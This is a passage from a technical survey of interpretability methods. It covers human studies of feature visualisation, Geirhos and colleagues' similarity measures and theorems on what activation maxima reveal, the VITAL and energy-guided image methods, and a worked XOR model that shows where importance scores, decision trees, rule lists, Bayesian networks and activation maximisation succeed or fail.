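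Measuring from the new baselines reverses the ranking of the two networks. In Zimmermann and colleagues' study, people scored 83 percent on the ResNet-50 and 80 percent on the transformer, but these scores are 23 points above the baseline for the ResNet-50 and about 26 points above it for the transformer.

But elimination can't fully explain why photographs did better than synthetic images. In one condition of Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so they couldn't rely on elimination. They were still right more often with a photograph (73 percent) than with a synthetic image (65 percent).

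Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that did not involve choosing between two photographs. In one, participants clicked where they expected a unit to respond in a new photograph. In the other, they described in their own words what the unit detects. The units came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. For each unit, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the unit, and heatmaps of where it responded in them. The analysis covered about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

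On the clicking task, a score of 50 means a click on a spot with average activation, and 100 means a click on the strongest spot. The median score was 86 for a transformer trained to classify labelled photographs, and between 71 and 80 for four newer models of similar size (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3). A model's performance on other tasks did not predict its score. This fits Zimmermann and colleagues' result, although six models is a small sample.

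DINOv2 had the lowest score, but participants were most confident in their descriptions of its units, so their confidence was a poor measure of how well they understood a unit. The study can't show how much the synthetic images contributed, because participants always saw them with photographs.

### Do synthetic images and photographs activate the same neurons?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared how InceptionV1 processes synthetic and real images. Two photographs of cats should activate many of the same neurons on the way to the output, because both contain paws and ears. A good visualisation of "cat" should activate those neurons too. If it gets a high score through different neurons, it reveals little about how the network recognises real cats.

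They tested the network's class outputs, because the correct interpretation of these units is obvious. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each with Olah and colleagues' method, and compared them with photographs that the network classified correctly.

The measure of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation between the activations that two images produce in the same layer. It ranks each image's activations by size and measures how well the two rankings agree. If four neurons have activations of 0, 1, 2 and 5 for one image and 1, 3, 4 and 9 for another, the correlation is 1 because the rankings are the same. A correlation of 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

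Even photographs of unrelated things share edges and colours, so a raw correlation is hard to judge. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled it:

normalised similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, s_same the average between photographs of the same class, and s_diff the average between photographs of different classes. Suppose these are 0.22, 0.30 and 0.20 in one layer. The normalised similarity is then (0.22 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.2. A value of 1 would mean that the visualisations resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble each other, and a value of 0 would mean that the visualisations resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do.

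The normalised similarity was roughly 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, a visualisation of a cat was no closer to photographs of cats than a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose in the last third. Some of this rise is expected, because the search maximises one of the network's outputs, so the layers just before the output have to respond in a way that produces a high score.

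Geirhos and colleagues accept that visualisations may differ from photographs in edges and textures, which early layers detect. But the similarity was also low in middle layers, where Olah and colleagues had described units that respond to parts of objects.

The normalisation can magnify noise when s_same and s_diff are close. If they are 0.215 and 0.200, a change of 0.003 in s_vis moves the result by 0.2. To limit this, Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the two differed by less than 0.01 and smoothed the results over neighbouring layers. They reached the same conclusion when they repeated the analysis with Pearson correlation and cosine similarity instead.

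Layout may explain part of the difference. The comparison treats a neuron that detects paws in the top left corner as unrelated to one that detects them in the centre. Photographs tend to show one object near the middle, while visualisations often repeat the same object across the whole picture. Comparing each channel's total activation over all positions would show how much layout matters.

The visualisations might also fail just because they differ from the images the network was trained on. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other sets of photographs, one of new pictures of the same classes and one of things that belong to none of the network's classes. Photographs of the same class in these sets still resembled each other much more than the visualisations resembled ordinary photographs, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar photographs therefore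 don't produce the same effect, although the visualisations may differ more from the training images than either set does.

The check covered one network, one method and only class outputs, so it doesn't show how well visualisations of units in the middle of a network would do. A visualisation could also pass the check and still be misleading. For example, if a unit responds to grass and most training photographs of cows show them on grass, a realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass could pass while wrongly suggesting that the unit detects cows.

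### What a maximum leaves open

Activation maximisation finds an input that activates a unit most strongly, but units with the same maximum can respond differently to other inputs. Suppose the activations of two units depend only on the share of a picture covered in stripes. The first unit's activation stays just above 0 until half the picture is striped, then climbs to 1. The second unit's activation climbs to just below 1 by the halfway point and barely rises after that. A search for the maximum returns a fully striped picture for both units, and a search for the minimum returns a picture without stripes. Yet a half-striped photograph gives the first unit an activation of almost 0 and the second almost 1.

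Someone who knows only these two extremes can predict 0.5 for every picture and will never be wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. Let D be any rule that predicts activations from the locations and values of the maximum and minimum. For each function f in a broad class, the same class contains a function f′ with the same extremes for which

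max over x of |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f′_max − f′_min) / 2

With the striped pictures, for example, the rule receives the same information about both units, so it has to make the same prediction for both on the half-striped photograph, and that prediction can't be close to both 0 and 1.

A second theorem covers an easier task, deciding whether an input's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. The extremes usually can't guarantee a correct answer here either. The table shows how the results depend on what the analyst already knows about the unit.

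| What the analyst knows about the unit | Is a good estimate of the activation guaranteed? | Is it certain which extreme the activation is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is part of a neural network | No | No |
| It is linear within each region of the input space | No | No |
| It always rises, or always falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex, meaning that it only curves upwards | No | No |
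| It can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is linear and has several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear and has one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Because the inputs have limits, knowing where a linear function of several inputs reaches its maximum and minimum may not be enough to predict its values elsewhere. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ can share a maximum at (1, 0) and a minimum at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty on the image could solve this problem. With a norm penalty, for example, the optimised image for a linear unit has the same pattern as the unit's weights, which determine how it responds to other images.

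The input that produces the highest activation may also lie far outside the range of real inputs. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied activation maximisation to a model that predicts human brain activity. The optimised input activated the model's face area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. The paper adds that this stronger response doesn't mean the model treats the input as a face in any everyday sense.

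### How much the worst case matters

The theorem rules out a guarantee that predictions from visualisations are correct, without showing that they are usually wrong. The proof shows that every prediction rule fails on some function, but networks aren't trained to make these rules fail. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn. How often training produces them is an open question.

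Borowski and colleagues' participants were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs. The first result is compatible with the theorem, because people's expectations may happen to suit the functions that networks learn. The theorem also applies to photographs, since two functions can share the same ten most activating photographs and differ everywhere else, so it can't explain why photographs were more useful. Geirhos and colleagues found that the network processes the two kinds of image differently, and they suggest that this might explain the gap.

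In practice, people who had learned to recognise a unit's strongest responses could predict little about the rest of its behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this for two networks with photographs that activated each unit slightly less strongly, at around the 99th percentile of its range instead of the very top. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the reference images were synthetic. It also fell sharply when they were photographs, and dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, so the less extreme photographs didn't seem to be a separate group that activated the units for a different reason.

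The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units in InceptionV1. Starting from strongly activating photographs, they ran activation maximisation and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. People had predicted a unit's behaviour more accurately when the direction changed less at the start of the search (a correlation of −0.36). The relationship weakened when they included all 512 steps, and how far the whole path departed from a straight line barely correlated with accuracy (0.02). They call this very preliminary evidence.

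Someone who controls a network can also alter its visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise against relying on visualisations to audit a network that someone else trained. For other work, they recommend using visualisations to suggest ideas rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence, such as photographs that produce strong activations.

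### Clearer images with VITAL

Part of the problem may be that older synthetic images are hard to recognise. Görgün and colleagues designed VITAL to produce clearer images by matching the activations of real photographs. They generated images of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for several networks, then tested whether CLIP, which was not used to generate them, could identify the class. For ResNet50, CLIP identified the correct class for 67 percent of VITAL's images, 13 percent of MACO's and 69 percent of real photographs. For one vision transformer, CLIP was correct slightly more often on VITAL's images (68 percent) than on photographs (65 percent).

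They also ran a study with 58 volunteers, which had three parts:

1. Participants rated how well an image of a class matched its name.
2. They rated how well an image of a unit inside the network matched photographs that strongly activate it.
3. They described an image in their own words, without seeing its name.

VITAL did best in all three parts. The last part is the most convincing, because participants had no label to guide them. A language model measured how close each description was to the correct class name, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than either competing method's. The second part gave VITAL an advantage, because the method builds its images from the same kind of strongly activating photographs that participants used to judge them.

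Unlike the work described above, a further study asked 42 people to predict what the network would do, using four class outputs and nine units inside ResNet50. For the class outputs, participants were right 100 percent of the time with VITAL and 93 percent with MACO, a difference of about three answers out of 42. For the units inside the network, they were right 95 percent of the time with VITAL, 89 percent with MACO and 87 percent with Olah and colleagues' method. All the reference images were synthetic, so the study does not show whether VITAL's images are as useful as photographs.

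A separate test with 90 units measured the probability that a synthetic image activates a unit more strongly than one of the unit's 50 most activating photographs. This probability was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for Olah and colleagues' method and 0.26 for MACO. Methods that search for a maximum therefore don't always produce stronger activations than real images do, especially when constraints limit the search.

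### What the reference photographs contribute

VITAL's clarity may come from the photographs it imitates rather than from the network. To visualise a class, it normally starts with 50 random photographs of that class, so someone has already used the label to choose suitable pictures. Görgün and colleagues varied these photographs for ResNet50 and measured how often CLIP recognised the result:

| Reference photographs | CLIP correct | ResNet50 correct |
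|---|---|---|
| 5 of the class | 57.6% | 99.5% |
| 50 of the class | 66.6% | 99.9% |
| 50 of the class, from the test data | 61.6% | 99.3% |
| With 5 from other classes mixed in | 61.0% | 100.0% |
| With 10 from other classes mixed in | 56.2% | 99.8% |
| With 20 from other classes mixed in | 47.3% | 99.9% |

Adding photographs of other things made the images much harder for CLIP to recognise, although ResNet50 still assigned almost all of them to the intended class. When Görgün and colleagues chose photographs without regard to class, the images lost coherence. The network stayed the same, so the photographs supply much of what makes an image recognisable.

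This is more serious when VITAL visualises a class because, in its usual form, it ignores the weights that turn the last activations into class scores. If someone swapped the weights for "ladybug" and "wasp", the network would call ladybugs wasps, but VITAL would produce the same image from the same ladybug photographs.

Adding relevance scores restores this final step. The image for one type of mushroom then lost its stem and showed only the cap and the colour of the spore print. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between images that people can understand and images that reflect how the network reaches its output. The complete mushroom is easier to recognise, but the partial one is probably closer to what the network relies on.

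To study a unit inside the network, an analyst could look at the patches of photographs that VITAL uses as references instead of generating a synthetic image. The synthetic image is worth the extra computation only if it helps people predict the unit's behaviour better than the patches do, for instance by removing a background that the unit ignores.

### Sampled images of DINOv3

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested their energy-guided sampling on 100 randomly chosen units of a sparse autoencoder variant trained on DINOv3. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a prompt whose generated image activates the unit. They adjusted each method to reach a similar activation, so that none could produce clearer pictures just by activating the unit less.

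Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, rated the images without knowing which method had produced them. Each rater saw four images at a time, described what they had in common, and rated how clear this common feature was from 1 to 4. Zhou and colleagues also used two automatic measures of image quality, QualiCLIP and NRQM.

| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating | GPT rating | Gemini rating |
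|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.5 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| Energy-guided sampling | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

The quality measures are weak evidence, because a diffusion model can make attractive pictures without any guidance from the unit. The ratings are more informative, because four separate samples would be unlikely to show the same thing if the diffusion model alone determined their content. The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for energy-guided sampling, with a variance of 0.251 compared with 0.264 for DiffExplainer and 0.292 for MACO. But there were only four raters, and they didn't have to predict how the unit would respond to a new photograph.

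Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows why such a prediction test is needed. They guided the sampling by a unit's activation and, to varying degrees, by how well the image matched a fixed text prompt. Across four of the resulting images, the match with the prompt rose almost tenfold and the content changed greatly, but the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. A clear image can therefore activate a unit strongly even though much of its content comes from another source, in this case the prompt.

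## What do the five methods report about the same small model?

Nobody knows everything a large network computes, so an analyst can't always tell what a method has missed. A model with three yes-or-no features is small enough that the analyst can check every result by hand.

### The model

Features A and C are independent flips of a fair coin, and B equals A 90 percent of the time. The model f outputs 1 when A and C differ and 0 when they are the same, a function known as exclusive or (XOR). f does not use B, and its output always equals the true label.

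| A | C | Output | Share of inputs | How often B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 90% |

A and C together determine the output, but neither alone helps to predict it. Whether A is 0 or 1, the output is 1 half the time.

### Four importance scores

The loss here is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Since f starts with no errors, its permutation and conditional scores are the share of outputs that become wrong.

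| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional importance | 0.18 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Leaving the feature out and retraining | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Training on this feature alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Permutation importance measures how much f relies on a column. Shuffling A changes its value in half the examples, and every change reverses the output, so the score is 0.5.

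Conditional importance measures how much f relies on the information A adds to the other features. The original A and its replacement each equal B with probability 0.9, independently of each other. They differ when exactly one of them equals B, which has probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Retraining without A measures how much accuracy a developer would lose by dropping it. The new model can output 1 when B and C differ, so it is wrong when B differs from A, which happens in a fraction 0.10 of cases. This is lower than the conditional score of 0.18 because the new model always uses the most likely value of A, while the conditional score uses a random replacement.

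The last row shows whether a feature is useful on its own. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses XOR to prove that a feature can have a high permutation score and still be unrelated to the outcome on its own, even if the features are independent. Ruling this out also requires the feature to be independent of the others among examples with the same outcome. A and C don't meet this condition, because A determines C when the output is 1. The proof uses cross-entropy, which gives an infinite penalty to a wrong prediction made with certainty, so the permutation scores of A and C would be infinite under that loss instead of 0.5.

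A's contribution depends on which other features the model has. Adding A to a model with no features or only B does not reduce the error. Adding it to a model with only C reduces the error from 0.5 to 0, and adding it to a model with B and C reduces the error from 0.1 to 0. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) divides such contributions into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. Here A is synergistic with C and largely redundant with B.

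SAGE averages a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features can be added. The version that breaks correlations gives A and C 0.25 each and B 0. If the version that preserves correlations rounds each averaged prediction to the more likely output, it gives A about 0.117, B 0.067 and C 0.317, so B receives credit although f ignores it.

### The tree

This is the same problem as with the bank model that approved applicants whose income and debt were both high or both low. No single split has any gain, so a greedy tree learner that stops at zero gain returns one leaf with a fidelity of 0.5.

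Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019) point out in *Top-down induction of decision trees* that this happens with every standard impurity measure. If the output is the XOR of two out of n features, a greedy learner may build a tree whose size grows exponentially with n before it does better than chance, although an optimal tree needs only four leaves.

Stopping at zero gain is a choice, however. By default, scikit-learn's *DecisionTreeClassifier*, part of a widely used Python library, also accepts splits with no gain and chooses at random between equally good ones. With data in exactly the proportions above, the result depends on the feature it picks for the root:

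- If it picks A, the next splits use C, and the tree has four leaves and a fidelity of 1.
- If it picks C, the next splits use A, with the same result.
- If it picks B, the next splits use C and the last ones A. The tree has eight leaves and a fidelity of 1, but its top question concerns a feature that f ignores.

If the analyst allows only two levels of questions, the tree that starts with B never tests A. It still has a fidelity of 0.9, so a reader might accept it and conclude that the model uses B and C. In a real sample, small chance imbalances would usually decide the first split. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) notes that a greedy learner then tends to pick an irrelevant feature.

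The best three-leaf tree has a fidelity of 0.75. It can split on A and then split one side on C, which makes that side exact and leaves the other side correct half the time. A fourth leaf makes the whole tree exact. An optimal tree algorithm that minimises error plus a penalty of λ per leaf therefore compares 0.5 + λ for one leaf with 4λ for four. It returns the exact tree whenever λ is below 1/6, and never returns a tree with two or three leaves.

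A full search isn't necessary here. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) introduced the SPLIT method. Under SPLIT, a root split on A or C counts as good because greedy splits below it produce an exact tree.

Another solution is to split on the feature with the most influence, which Blanc and colleagues define as the probability that flipping a feature changes the output. The influence is 1 for A and C and 0 for B, so this method also finds the four-leaf tree. It requires only black-box access. When a feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, its permutation importance is half its influence, because shuffling changes only half the values. An analyst who already has the permutation scores therefore knows which features to try first.

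### The rule list

Suppose each rule may contain only one condition, such as "A = 1". Any such condition covers half the inputs, and the output is 1 for half of those. The first rule is therefore wrong on a quarter of all inputs, which later rules can't correct, so fidelity can't exceed 0.75. This list reaches that limit:

1. If A = 1, output 1.
2. Otherwise, if C = 1, output 1.
3. Otherwise, output 0.

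With two conditions per rule, an exact list is possible:

1. If A = 1 and C = 0, output 1.
2. Otherwise, if A = 0 and C = 1, output 1.
3. Otherwise, output 0.

Bayesian rule lists and CORELS can find this list easily if their candidates include pairs of conditions, because inputs with A = 1 and C = 0 always produce a 1. If the analyst's records lack A, the best list uses B instead and has a fidelity of 0.9.

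The exact list gets long when more features interact. The XOR of k features is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, writes it as 2ᵏ⁻¹ rules with k conditions each, so two features need two rules and ten need 512.

### The Bayesian network

A learner that compares only pairs of variables finds that A and B share 0.53 bits of information. Every other pair shares none, including each feature paired with the output. The PC algorithm therefore keeps only the link between A and B. The resulting network gives the output a probability of 0.5 whatever values the features take.

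A greedy search that adds one arrow at a time has the same problem. With 1,000 examples in exactly the proportions above and the Bayesian information criterion as the score, adding an arrow from A to the output lowers the score by 3.5 points, because the table gains one probability and the fit doesn't improve. The same is true of an arrow from C. Adding both arrows carries a penalty of 10.4 points but raises the log-likelihood by 693. The best graph therefore scores far higher, but the search never reaches it because the first step lowers the score.

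Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, propose also testing whether a variable depends on two others jointly. A and C together share 1 bit with the output, which is all the information it contains. B and C together share 0.53 bits with it, so the learner also has to check that B adds nothing once A is known. The data alone don't show which of A, C and the output depends on the other two, because each is the XOR of the others. The analyst can tell that it is the output, because a model's output can't determine its inputs.

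The completed network contains both the exact table for the output and the relation between A and B, so it can make predictions when A is missing. If B = 1 and C = 0, A is 1 with probability 0.9, so the output is also 1 with probability 0.9. The exact tree and rule list can't provide this figure because they contain no information about the relation between A and B. The figure doesn't apply if someone overwrites B with 1 in every record, because f doesn't depend on B.

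### Activation maximisation

Gradient ascent needs values between 0 and 1, so the model has to be extended. One function that matches f wherever both features are 0 or 1 is

g(a, c) = a + c − 2ac

Its derivatives are 1 − 2c for a and 1 − 2a for c. With a step size of 0.5, and with values outside the range from 0 to 1 cut off, the search from (0.6, 0.4) goes as follows:

| Step | a | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
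| Start | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At each step, the difference between a and c doubles until it reaches the limit. The search therefore ends at (1, 0) if a starts above c, and at (0, 1) if a starts below c, as it does at (0.4, 0.6). At (0.5, 0.5) both derivatives are 0, so the search doesn't move. Other starts with equal values, such as (0.6, 0.6), reach this point in one step and stay there.

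A single run therefore finds at most one of the two patterns that produce a 1. An analyst who saw only (1, 0) might conclude that f responds to a high A and a low C. Five random starts would find both patterns with probability 15/16. B keeps its starting value because the derivative with respect to B is 0. If B starts at 0.7, it is still 0.7 in the final input, and a reader could mistake this for a value that raises the output.

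The result also depends on how the function behaves between the real inputs. Adding 16a(1 − a)c(1 − c) to g changes nothing on the real examples, where both features are 0 or 1, but it moves the maximum to (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 1.5. The search would then return an input that never occurs. In a neural network, training determines the outputs between real inputs, and the data may hardly constrain them.

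### Inversion

Inverting an output of 1 gives two patterns. Either A is 1 and C is 0, or A is 0 and C is 1. B can have either value in both patterns, but among real inputs with an output of 1, B equals A in 90 percent of cases.

A decoder trained to minimise squared error would return the average of these inputs, which is 0.5 for every feature. It would return the same average for an output of 0, so its reconstructions would not show whether A and C differ, even though the analyst can tell this from the output.

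### What each method found and missed

| Method | What the analyst learns | What the analyst misses |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | f relies equally on A and C | A and C matter only in combination; B could often replace A |
| Conditional importance, or retraining without the feature | B can largely replace A | f relies on A as much as on C |
| Greedy tree that stops at zero gain | Nothing, though a fidelity of 0.5 exposes the failure | The whole rule |
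| Tree with four leaves, or list with two conditions per rule | The exact rule | The relation between A and B |
| Bayesian network learned from pairs | A and B are related | Everything about the output |
| Bayesian network that tries A and C together | The exact rule and the relation between A and B | Whether A influences B or the reverse |
| Activation maximisation, one start | One pattern that produces a 1 | The other pattern; that B is irrelevant |
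| Inversion of the output 1 | Both patterns, with B free | Which of them produced the output |

### Which results depend on this model

The failures of the greedy tree and the pairwise network depend on the coins being exactly fair. Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach (2019) prove in *ID3 Learns Juntas for Smoothed Product Distributions* that a standard greedy algorithm learns XOR functions of a limited number of independent features, given enough examples and no feature too close to a fair coin.

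Suppose A and C are each 1 with probability 0.6. Splitting on either then has a gain of 0.019, compared with 0.012 for B, and the greedy tree becomes exact after the next split. With 1,000 examples, an arrow from A to the output raises the log-likelihood by about 19 points, well above the penalty of 3.5, so the network search can also add a first arrow. An analyst who can query the model could use this by generating inputs in which 0 and 1 are not equally likely.

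Blanc and colleagues concede that real data are "unlikely to be 'parity-like'", where parity means XOR extended to any number of features. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) also suggests that such relations may be uncommon in nature. The largest accuracy gaps between greedy and optimal trees that Babbar and colleagues cite are about 10 percentage points, so a fidelity of 0.5 where 1 is possible is an extreme case.

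The importance scores are this simple partly because f is always right. If a random 10 percent of the labels were wrong, every non-zero score in the first three rows of the importance table would fall by a fifth. The permutation score of A, for example, would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. *LUCID* (2026) defines these three scores by the change in the model's predictions instead of the rise in its error, so under its definition the permutation score of A would still be 0.5.

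Activation maximisation could reach either of two equally high peaks, and the starting point alone determined which one. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) reports that searches in real networks often reach similar images from different random starts. But similar images don't prove that a unit responds to only one pattern, because a face detector in one image classifier responded to both human and lion faces. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), searches that began with a real photograph sometimes produced the same type of image and sometimes a different one, such as a close-up of a fishing reel.

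A's permutation score differs from its other scores because A and B are correlated, which is a more common cause of such gaps. If B equalled A 99 percent of the time, the conditional score would fall to about 0.02 and the accuracy lost by retraining without A would fall to 0.01, but the permutation score would still be 0.5.
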